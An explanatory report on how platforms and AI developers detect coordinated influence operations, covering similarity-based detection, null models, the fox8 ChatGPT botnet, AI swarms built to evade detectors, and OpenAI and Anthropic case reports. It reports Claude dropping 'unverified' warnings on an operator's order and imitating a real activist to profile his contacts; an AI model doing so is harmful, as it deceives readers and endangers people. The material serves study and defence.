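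The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in the EU on 31 August 2026. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks will apply to it from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it is uncertain how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation rests on the search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, but most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one. They think the duty would let regulators examine the underlying model more broadly even if that argument failed. The Commission has yet to settle whether the duty covers chats without web searches, such as three weeks of encouragement about prime numbers.

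## Coordinated networks of ordinary posts

Some social media accounts only appear to be unrelated. One organisation may run dozens of them without posting much that a moderator would remove.

On 22 August 2019, the Twitter account @IamTyraJackson praised Warrick Dunn, a retired American football player who helps build houses for single mothers. The tweet received almost 290,000 likes, and Dunn's former coach shared it. Warren and Linvill, two researchers at Clemson University, believe the account belonged to the successors of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that the US special counsel indicted over its online campaign around the 2016 election. They think the tweet was meant to attract followers. The account and others they associated with it also posted about racism in policing and attacked Joe Biden, then running for president.

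In 2018, @PoliteMelanie, another account that Linvill and Warren attributed to Russia, joked that criticising Trump in a book was unfair, like criticising the Amish on television. They report in *Russian Trolls Can be Surprisingly Subtle, and Often Fun to Read* (2019) that the tweet won the *Chicago Tribune*'s "Tweet of the Week" contest.

Such posts helped the operation. *Engaging with others*, a study of the agency's English-language tweets from 2015 to 2017, found that contact with outsiders was key to introducing new troll accounts. But a moderator who saw only the Dunn tweet would have had no reason to object to it, and deleting it would have removed a true and cheerful story. We also can't tell from the likes whether the account's later posts changed anybody's mind.

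### Judging behaviour as well as content

Facebook responded to such operations by judging what accounts did as well as what they posted. Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, writes in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of the content in these campaigns isn't provably false and would be acceptable political discourse if real supporters shared it. Facebook therefore looks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for groups of accounts that work together and mislead others about who they are. It had taken down more than 50 such networks in the previous year. After one takedown in the Philippines, Gleicher told reporters that the accounts would have stayed up if they had been authentic, according to the Inquirer's *Takedown of accounts not related to content*.

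Meta has since changed the definition. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies the term to operations in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so the term can now cover networks with other aims.

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) separates such a campaign into its actor, behaviour and content. In 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. The content was false, because there had been no accident. The behaviour was deceptive, because the accounts posed as unconnected locals to give the impression of mounting panic. The actor was the Internet Research Agency. Officials soon recognised the hoax, but the US government and the major platforms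 took years to confirm who had run the accounts. Nothing was wrong with the content of the Dunn tweet, so only the behaviour and the actor could count against it.

Anyone can see the content of a post, but the platform has far better records of behaviour and actors than outsiders do. François therefore wants more scrutiny of how companies enforce these rules, since a takedown can remove political speech during an election.

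Judging posts by their content can also catch the wrong people. According to a Facebook report cited in the CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts to build an audience, and real people unwittingly share memes that the campaigns made. A rule about fake accounts avoids both problems and applies equally to every political opinion, but it does little when the people coordinating use their own names.

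### The Stop the Steal report

On the night of the US election in November 2020, supporters of Donald Trump started a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, based on the false claim that the election was being stolen from him. Facebook removed it two days later for casting doubt on the election and calling for violence. By then the group had more than 360,000 members, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), and its supporters moved to other groups. On 6 January 2021 a pro-Trump crowd stormed the US Capitol.

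A Facebook task force then studied what had gone wrong, and BuzzFeed News published the text of its internal report. The task force found that moderators could not act on posts and comments because these "individually tended not to violate" the rules, even when hate and misinformation surrounded them. Moderators could remove a whole group or page only after it exceeded a threshold for violations, and they assessed each group or page separately.

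If the threshold is ten violations and the same few people run four groups with six violations each, all four groups stay up, although together they have 24. In practice, Facebook also classified Stop the Steal and the later "Storm the Capitol" events differently, so it could not count their violations together.

Not all of the posts were harmless, though. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* cites a table in the report showing that nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all groups about politics and social issues. Group size may explain part of the difference, since a large, busy group reaches five such items sooner than a small one. Even so, a gap of almost fifty to one would have been hard to miss if someone had compared the groups as a set.

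The task force also found that 67% of the people who joined the groups came through invitations, and that 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others. Of these 137, 88 were administrators of other Stop the Steal groups, and 125 had probably disguised where they lived. A single invitation to join a group looks harmless, so only someone who counted invitations by sender could see this pattern.

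The movement also had plenty of ordinary support. A third of the members joined without an invitation, and 82% of the inviters invited fewer than ten people. The groups grew substantially despite Facebook's limits on invitations.

To find out whether the most active supporters were connected, the researchers picked 6,450 people who had posted the most claims that the election was illegitimate, in the widest variety of terms. About 63% had exchanged messages with others in the set or interacted with their posts. The connected share rose to 77% when the researchers added contacts who used similar language. The 63% figure is better evidence of a cohesive movement, because the researchers found the added people by following connections. But the report doesn't compare this group with equally active posters on another topic, such as gardening, many of whom presumably also know one another.

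Members of this wider network posted 33% more hate and 31% more violence and incitement than the community around them. The report calls the harm "more than the sum of its parts" and concludes that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", meaning harm from real people who organise openly. Most administrators were authentic, so the rules on fake accounts didn't apply to them.

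The task force recognised that this gap would not be easy to close. It said that at the time it was very hard to tell a coordinated effort to discredit the election from the free expression of frightened and confused people, and that a democratic or human rights movement might use the same techniques to grow quickly. For example, a tenants' association organising a rent strike could have invitation figures just like those of Stop the Steal.

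Facebook said the report was not definitive and came from one of many teams. Its spokesman Andy Stone blamed the violence on the attackers and those who encouraged them. The report states that the movement helped incite the attack, but its data can't show whether earlier removals would have prevented the attack, since the organisers also promoted their cause at rallies and in the media. Joan Donovan, then research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, was less forgiving, telling BuzzFeed News that everybody had known something like Stop the Steal was coming and that the organisers had not used the tricks Russia used in 2016 to hide.

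Facebook soon tried a different approach on the Patriot Party, a movement that partly grew out of Stop the Steal. Staff tracked how its slogans spread through the existing network, and restricted groups that people joined in large numbers after a ban. The report credits this approach with keeping the movement small. But only 1.1% of members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against, so the party may simply have been less popular.

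In *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, Gleicher (2021) announced a rule against "coordinated social harm", which lets Facebook act against the core of a network even if its members are real people. The company first used it against people linked to Querdenken, a German movement against covid restrictions. The rule covers tightly organised groups that repeatedly break Facebook's other rules, so it would apply to people who organise to post incitement, but probably not to a movement whose members mostly follow the rules. SpaceDaily reported that David Agranovich, Facebook's threat disruption director, said the company had to distinguish harmful networks from people who "organically come together to organize for social change".

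### How software looks for coordination

Researchers outside the platforms usually can't see invitations or private messages, so they look for accounts whose public activity is suspiciously similar. The usual method has four steps.

1. **List what each account shares, and when.** *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five kinds of evidence: resharing the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and resharing the same source within a short time of its posting.
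2. **Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.** Sharing something rare counts for more than sharing something popular.
3. **Keep only the strongest links.** The software discards weak similarities and often discards accounts with few strong connections too.
4. **Examine the clusters that remain.** A person reads the posts and tries to work out who is behind them.

The second step involves some simple mathematics. If n of the N accounts in a collection shared a link, one common formula gives that link a weight of ln(N/n). Each account then becomes a list of numbers, with the weight of each link it shared and zero for each link it didn't. The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

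similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if the accounts have no links in common.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 accounts, and Ada, Ben and Cleo each shared two links. Every pair of them has one link in common, so without weights every pair would have a similarity of 0.50.

| Pair | Link they both shared | Accounts that shared it | Similarity with weights |
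|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | An obscure page attacking a bakery | 4 | 0.92 |
| Ben and Cleo | A storm warning | 100 | 0.37 |
| Ada and Cleo | The election result | 500 | 0.04 |

If the software keeps only similarities above 0.8, Ada and Ben remain linked and Cleo drops out. Ada and Ben may work for the same propaganda office, or they may be neighbours who had the same bad bun.

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) applied the method on a large scale. It compared accounts by whom they reshared and by the hashtags, links, vocabulary and images they used. It then removed the weaker connections and merged the five resulting networks into one. This left 542 of the 49,333 users who had some similarity to another user, or about 1.1%, in eleven clusters. The researchers examined each cluster by hand and found that accounts in some of them had pasted the same text over and over.

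What a detection method discards determines which mistakes it makes. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) removed weak connections and then accounts that weren't central to the network, on the theory that coordinated accounts resemble many of their peers. The researchers chose this strict filter to avoid accusing ordinary users, and presumably missed some coordinated accounts as a result.

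*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) reports that analyses that keep each kind of coordination separate find the most central accounts and reveal groups that a merged network would miss. But a merged network can combine several weak signs of coordination that would mean little on their own.

### Chance, fans and activists

Software that keeps the strongest connections between accounts will always find some, even when nobody has coordinated. Suppose 1,000 people who have never been in contact each share 10 news stories picked at random from the same 100. Two of them will have one story in common on average. But there are 499,500 pairs, so by chance about 335 will have at least five stories in common, and about 16 of those will have at least six. The software would rank those 16 pairs as the most strongly connected.

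A better procedure is to first work out how much similarity to expect from accounts that act independently, a baseline called a null model. In the example, the expected number of chance pairs falls below one only at seven shared links, so a careful researcher would ignore pairs with fewer.

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, built their approach on tests of this kind. They warn that common methods pick out groups of accounts even when the accounts acted independently or had an expected reason to act alike. They could nearly always find a set of accounts with statistically significant coordination, but the density of that set did not indicate how well the method recovered real operations. Density alone is therefore poor evidence of a campaign.

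*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) combines several weak indicators against a null-model baseline, because slight similarities in two accounts' hashtags and reshares may be suspicious only when considered together. This works best when the indicators are independent, which they aren't among fans of the same singer, because their shared enthusiasm explains both the hashtags and the reshares.

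The accuracy of these methods is also hard to measure. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* tests eight versions of its approach on accounts that platforms had linked to information operations, but those labels don't specify which accounts coordinated directly with each other. The platforms also presumably missed some operations, and a method that detected one of these would have it counted as a false positive.

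Even a perfect detector of coordination would not show whether the coordination was authentic or harmful. When a singer releases an album, thousands of fans post the same link and hashtag within the hour. Charities give supporters a message to paste. Shannon McGregor, a University of North Carolina researcher quoted by CJR, calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful. Inauthentic behavior can also occur without coordination, as when one person runs a single fake account.

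The last step therefore needs a person, preferably one with access to the platform's records. Anyone can see from public posts that fifty accounts pasted the same paragraph at noon, but someone with registration details and login records might also find that the accounts all belong to one office.

### Learning from earlier campaigns

In *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues describe their 2020 study in *Science Advances*, which found that software could often recognise troll posts from their content. This finding is a serious challenge to Facebook's view that content is an unreliable signal.

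Researchers collected millions of posts from 2015 to 2018 that Twitter and Reddit had attributed to Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns, and tens of millions of posts by politically engaged Americans. For each post, they recorded features such as its timing, length, emotional tone and links to news sites, and how it related to what everyone else was posting. They then trained a classifier on part of a campaign and tested whether it could recognise other parts, such as the next month's posts. Across 463 experiments on four campaigns, the classifier consistently distinguished troll posts from normal ones.

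Each sign was weak evidence by itself. For example, ordinary users who linked to a local news story tended to mention local people, such as the mayor, while Russian trolls sometimes linked to the same kind of story but mentioned Hillary Clinton. One such post doesn't show that its author is a troll, because many real people also mention Clinton in unrelated posts, but a classifier trained on millions of posts can learn that the combination is more common among trolls.

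Alizadeh and colleagues think the method worked because of how troll offices operate. To shift a conversation, an office has to produce many posts, and it hires fairly low-skilled workers to write them. The posts are consistent because many of these workers are foreigners who have to learn what a normal post looks like, and because their managers probably judge them all by the same targets.

The result suggests that harm of this kind can sometimes be detected in a post's text, but it doesn't mean that a moderator can judge a single post without further information. Although the classifier judged one post at a time, it needed examples of campaigns that platforms had already exposed, and some of its features compared each post with the rest of the conversation. Troll posts also made up a large share of the test data. They are presumably much rarer in live traffic, so the classifier's flags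 would be less reliable there.

The classifier also goes out of date. The features that set troll posts apart differed between campaigns and changed over time as trolls tried new tactics and ordinary users reacted to the news. The researchers found no stable set of features that would detect every campaign, so a developer would have to keep retraining the classifier on new examples.

### Accounts run with AI

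A campaign that writes its posts with a language model doesn't need many low-skilled workers, and it can word every post differently. Researchers discovered the best-documented early case because its operator had carelessly posted some of ChatGPT's refusals. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase common in such refusals, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

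Most of these accounts probably belonged to people who were talking about ChatGPT. But the Indiana University researchers noticed that many of the apparent bots linked to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news, and they found 1,140 accounts that linked to these sites. The accounts used stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. About 81% of the refusals were responses to requests for harmful content, but harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this doesn't mean that most of the network's posts were harmful.

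Tools that analysed one account at a time did badly. Botometer, a widely used bot detector that uses more than a thousand features of an account, detected almost none of the 1,140 accounts. Even human experts could not easily identify the accounts by looking at them individually.

The researchers then averaged the scores that OpenAI's detector of AI-written text gave to each account's tweets, and labelled accounts with an average above 52.7 as bots. On a test set with equal numbers of bots and people, this gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.84 out of 1. That score is inflated because they chose the threshold that gave the best result on the same data. The same threshold labelled 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%) as bots. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted only one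 or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60.

The connections between the accounts were more revealing. On average, each bot followed about 13 others in the network, with much less variation than among real users. Two bots were also about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts from a comparison group interested in AI.

Yang and Menczer conclude that these patterns make the botnet detectable. That is plausible, but they didn't run a coordination detector to check. They also selected accounts that linked to the same three websites, so the shared links are unsurprising. The pattern of following is stronger evidence because it played no part in the selection.

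More advanced networks may be harder to find. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content. Under this definition, the agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Coordination detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent, so varying the tone and content would make the detectors less effective.

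There is some evidence that AI already makes older detection tools less effective. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites the BotSim experiment, in which bot detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet run by a language model. BotSim tested whether detectors could recognise individual bots, which Botometer had already failed to do with the fox8 accounts, so it is weaker evidence about methods that compare accounts with one another.

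Rewording removes only some of the similarities. If Ada and Ben are both bots that promote the page about the bakery, a language model can write entirely different captions for them, but their similarity by links is still 0.92. Detection is harder if the campaign only aims to make people feel that Mill Street is in decline, because its accounts don't need to have any links, hashtags or sentences in common. The company whose model writes the posts may have a record of the requests, but the platform can see only the gloomy posts themselves.

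Researchers don't yet know how much difference full swarms would make. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) argues that studies should measure how swarm-like an operation is, for example how far its accounts adapt to feedback and divide up the work, instead of treating every use of AI as a swarm. It warns that until researchers validate such measures, estimates of how much influence these networks have and how well defences work may be unreliable.

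One response is to look at how an account decides what to do next. In *Beyond content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) call methods based on content or networks "increasingly brittle" and instead treat each account's activity as a sequence of decisions. The fox8 botnet offers some support for this. Its accounts tended towards the same mix of about 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% reshares, while the human accounts varied much more. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose what kind of tweet each account posted, and how often.

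## Influence operations seen from the AI developer's side

A social media company usually discovers an influence operation after the posts have begun to circulate. The company whose AI model helps write them may see it sooner, while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic says this often lets it stop an operation before it gets going. But Anthropic can't see where the text goes after it leaves the chatbot, so its investigators have to search news sites and social media for the published version, as any outside researcher would.

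Most of what the developer sees of an influence operation looks like editing. Operators ask the model to translate an article, shorten it, correct the grammar or make it sound local. In October 2025, OpenAI placed such requests in its "gray zone". By then it had reported on more than 40 networks in under two years, and those networks mostly used AI to speed up work they were already doing.

Refusing all such requests would take a useful tool away from translators, publishers and students. It could also help scammers. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and someone checking a suspicious message has to paste it in.

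One of OpenAI's hacking cases shows the kind of pattern its investigators look for across accounts. In a cluster of Korean-language accounts, each was used for one narrow task, such as adapting a browser extension for Apple's App Store, and many were active during the same short periods. Adapting a browser extension is common programming work, but few programmers do it at the same times as a group of other single-purpose accounts.

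### Seventy newsrooms in one account

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a commercial network called GTG-54002 (GTG for "Generative Threat Group"), which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles and shared them.

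Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. The prompts followed a template that fixed the data format, the length and the number of links to other articles on the same site. The links were meant to improve the sites' search rankings.

The network often rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different readers. For example, one site could present a cut in heating subsidies as the government abandoning pensioners, while another could present it as the government finally ending wasteful spending. Both articles would be ordinary opinionated journalism, and a moderator would have no reason to block either. Only someone who saw both versions and knew that the same customer had ordered them could tell that the publisher had no position on the subsidies.

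The network also added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. Anthropic believes it took whichever side a client was paying for. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo usually supported the Congolese government, particularly over minerals and tensions with Rwanda. Those articles were less than 4% of the total, which alone is weak evidence of a special interest, but most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks also had ties to Congo. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict, though it couldn't confirm who had paid and found no sign that a government ran the network.

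Several signals gave the network away, and none of them was visible in a single article.

| Signal | What one article or comment shows | What the investigators compared |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | An ordinary web address | About 70 sites, all registered from France within ten weeks and running on the same infrastructure |
| Timing | A report on Congo and Rwanda | Almost identical reports on several sites, published within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025 |
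| Bylines | A journalist's name | The names on the articles and the absence of any such journalists |
| Commenters | A reader's opinion | More than 250 accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025, many with AI-generated photos |

Each signal could have an innocent explanation. A newspaper chain hosts its titles together and may run the same agency report on all of them at the same minute, and some columnists use pen names. But a chain doesn't usually pretend that its titles are unrelated.

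Readers saw seventy separate newsrooms, but the requests for all of them came from a single account, so Anthropic could find both versions of a story in one place. That is a great advantage over a social media company, which has to work out which accounts belong together. Other operators spread their requests across accounts. A man in Bangladesh who had Claude fabricate news for rural voters rotated among 29 accounts, which Anthropic had to link first.

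The working methods of influence operations are also common in marketing. A Kenyan operator had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion, and used the same template word for word to promote retail brands. OpenAI found a similar mix in an operation that promoted a news brand in Africa while producing advertisements for Russian companies, including unlicensed gambling sites. A detector that looks for templates and bulk orders will also flag many advertising agencies.

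### Russian state-media desks

The four Russian state-media accounts in the same report served real newsrooms. One belonged to a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news, polling data and opposition posts into articles in Russian. A contractor used it to write articles in Spanish for Sputnik's Latin American service. An employee of a state-owned outlet used it for captions, tickers and voice-over scripts, at least one of which went on air. Anthropic detected the accounts itself, then searched published material for Claude's text and found an exact match in a Sputnik Africa post on X.

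Some of this was hardly covert, since people who watch RT can easily find out that the Russian state funds it. A caption written by Claude misleads them no more than one written by a staff member. Other parts were deceptive. The former editor's stories passed through a chain of Russian and Moldovan outlets, which made a single claim seem to have several independent sources. The contractor supplied a Telegram channel that posed as independent local commentary. The former editor also helped spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

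In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Nobody could see this from the finished article, but a moderator who could also read the conversation would have had good reason to look further.

### A think tank with borrowed experts

OpenAI published several cases of its own in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the first to involve an apparently invented institution. AI-written social media posts led investigators to the website of the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. The site listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that ranked Russia favorably.

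ChatGPT had written replies to users of the newsletter site Substack and posts promoting the institute's articles. It also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck") that criticised Ukraine and the EU. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to hide any linguistic trace of Russian. A typical post only invited people to read an article, so a moderator would have had no reason to object to it.

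The articles did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. One article on migration, for example, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another page called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" of parties the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. Unusually, this clue was in the text itself, but it showed only that the text had been carelessly translated from a Slavic language, which is not an offence.

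*OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whose work the site had posted, said she had no connection with it. The institute denied that it was illegitimate and argued that citations of its work by third parties are not evidence of coordination. That is a fair point, but it doesn't account for the 34 copied articles. OpenAI could not establish how the Russian operators, the institute and a few real people who seem to have represented it in Israel were related.

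### Americans who were not American

Two China-linked campaigns relied more on false identities than on false claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, a concern many real Americans share. They posed as ordinary Americans and shared the results beside links to genuine news stories about the power grid. The second group requested cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that they show President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

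OpenAI inferred who they probably were from their requests and files. The first group wrote in Simplified Chinese, reached ChatGPT through connections that hid their location, and uploaded a report on their own strategy. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In the second group, a user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for commenters who flood a website on command.

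OpenAI has an interest in this case because it depends on data centres and because accounts connected with the second group had spread false stories about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Publicity about Chinese propaganda against data centres could also make it easier to dismiss local residents who object to one. The evidence does not support dismissing them, since most of the posts got little or no response.

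### False fronts

The campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, did better. OpenAI calls the Iranian campaign "Bogus Bylines". *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) begins with a column from that campaign, which appeared in a small Florida newspaper under the name of an invented author, Ervin B. Hoskins. The column warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran.

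Hoskins was one of seven invented writers whose names appeared on almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The people behind the operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. An American who opposed the war could have written the same column honestly. The deception was in the byline, and OpenAI could see, as the editors could not, that the people behind it wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Persian and seemed to be in Iran.

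The Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. The center's employees in Latin America apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny.

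In their reports, the Russians said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place. After a Polish website covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

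A request for help with a report to the boss is normally harmless, but these reports described the operation. They even discussed pay, hiring and firing, which persuaded OpenAI that the Russians ran the think tank and were not just watching it. This time the operators had typed in the missing context themselves. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers who studied the Russian troll accounts, told NPR that this attempt to save work "helped get them caught". But the operators sometimes took credit in the reports for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against public evidence.

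### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spreads. Ben Nimmo published the scale in 2020 and brought it into use at OpenAI after he joined the company. According to Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, measuring spread is attractive because investigators can observe it from the moment of posting, whereas they seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve. The table shows where the two companies placed their 2026 cases.

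| Category | How far the material travels | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan tweets; China-linked accounts |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | GTG-54002; an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia; impersonation of an Iranian activist |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (at the low end); Iranian state propaganda offices; fabricated news in Bangladesh; a campaign directed from the United Arab Emirates |
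| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media | Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic; Bogus Bylines |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

Anthropic did not rate the Russian state-media desks. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the operations OpenAI tracks are rated above One or Two. Even an operation rated Three can have a small audience. The Bangladeshi videos were rated Three because they appeared on several channels and platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts.

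The higher ratings partly reflect the choice of outlet. The campaign in the Central African Republic got a Four because a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up broadcast its material every day, so the campaign didn't have to win an audience first. Ratings also depend on how other people react. Johnson cites the fact-checks and official denials that the October campaigns provoked as signs of their success. A government might therefore keep a hoax's rating down by ignoring it, but that isn't always a good reason to do so.

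The scale can also make a dangerous operation look minor. In the activist case, people whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group copied a real man's Telegram account and had Claude imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. They drew on about 52,000 messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operation rated a Two. A file like that could put someone in prison if the Iranian authorities got hold of it, even if the public never saw it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises the same general problem, that the scale works better for operations meant to go viral than for those that don't need a wide audience.

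### Whether the campaigns change opinions

Three days before OpenAI announced its two highest-rated cases, DiResta (2026) asked in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all. She accepts that AI can increase their quantity and quality. The October cases don't settle her question. Editors published the articles and officials reacted to the hoaxes, but the cases don't show what readers came to believe.

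Researchers disagree about how much AI has improved the quality of influence operations. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had changed their speed and scale more clearly than their sophistication, which researchers had expected it to increase. Linvill thinks the Iranian campaign did benefit from better writing. He told NPR that a few years earlier, such an operation would have struggled to produce English that legitimate outlets would print.

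Nimmo said in 2024 that AI did not solve the main problem of distribution, Michigan Public reported. The false fronts got around this by reaching the existing audiences of real publications. According to NPR, OpenAI found that this reached more people than fake social media accounts did. GTG-54002 had seventy outlets of its own, but very few people read them.

The audiences for influence operations are often tiny. One of the Russian state-media posts that Anthropic matched to Claude's text had about 2,090 views on Telegram. If every view came from a different person and the post had the same effect as the false vaccine claims on Facebook, about 1.5 percentage points, it would have persuaded about 31 people.

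Experiments with chatbots have found larger effects. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), David Rand discusses evidence that a conversation with an AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates. Such results have little bearing on a stranger's comment on electricity prices, but they are relevant to the impersonated activist, whose contacts were having a conversation.

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that to claim a campaign had influence, researchers must measure how people's behaviour changed compared with what would have happened without it, and that views and shares are useful only as steps towards that estimate. This standard is right in principle but very hard to meet, because nobody can randomly assign people to see a covert Russian operation's articles, and those who choose to read them probably differed from everyone else beforehand.

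Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren measured something easier. They tracked 11 invented stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign had planted through paid influencers. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht". The researchers counted what share of posts about Zelenskyy on X contained the word before and after the story appeared:

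share = posts with "Zelenskyy" and "yacht" / posts with "Zelenskyy"

The share rose from a baseline near zero to an average of about 8% in the week after a story's release, the researchers explain in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. At that rate, if a million posts mentioned Zelenskyy that week, about 80,000 of them would have been about the yacht.

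Linvill argues that the Russians wanted to change what people talked about more than what they believed, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion. The 8% presumably includes people who were mocking or debunking the story, which would count as success if the aim was to change the conversation but not if it was to persuade. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, and stories that get little attention tend to be documented less, so the average for everything the campaign planted is probably lower.

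### Cases that nobody reports

The developers' evidence has a similar bias, because they can describe only the operations they catch. Anthropic also says it publishes the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, which could make operations look more impressive than they usually are. Early intervention could make them look less impressive. Anthropic stopped GTG-54002 before it had built a real audience, so its low rating doesn't measure how far it might have spread.

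Careless operators are probably overrepresented as well. The Russian operators wrote up their own campaign in ChatGPT, and the China-linked group uploaded its strategy. Iranian propagandists hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude their jobs and the names of their institutions. A disciplined operator who only submits an article for translation and copies the answer leaves investigators far less evidence.

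Some cases were discovered only because somebody outside the company noticed them. Anthropic began its Central African Republic inquiry after a tip from researchers who track Wagner, and its Kenya inquiry after a tip from OpenAI. Operators also use several companies' models, so each company may see only part of the work. Outsiders cannot check most of these findings because they have no access to the accounts.

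Some influence operations may not need an AI company's service. The Chinese strategy that OpenAI reported on in February 2026 favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No developer receives those requests, so a translation made this way goes undetected unless somebody notices it after publication.

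## Training data in which every example passes screening

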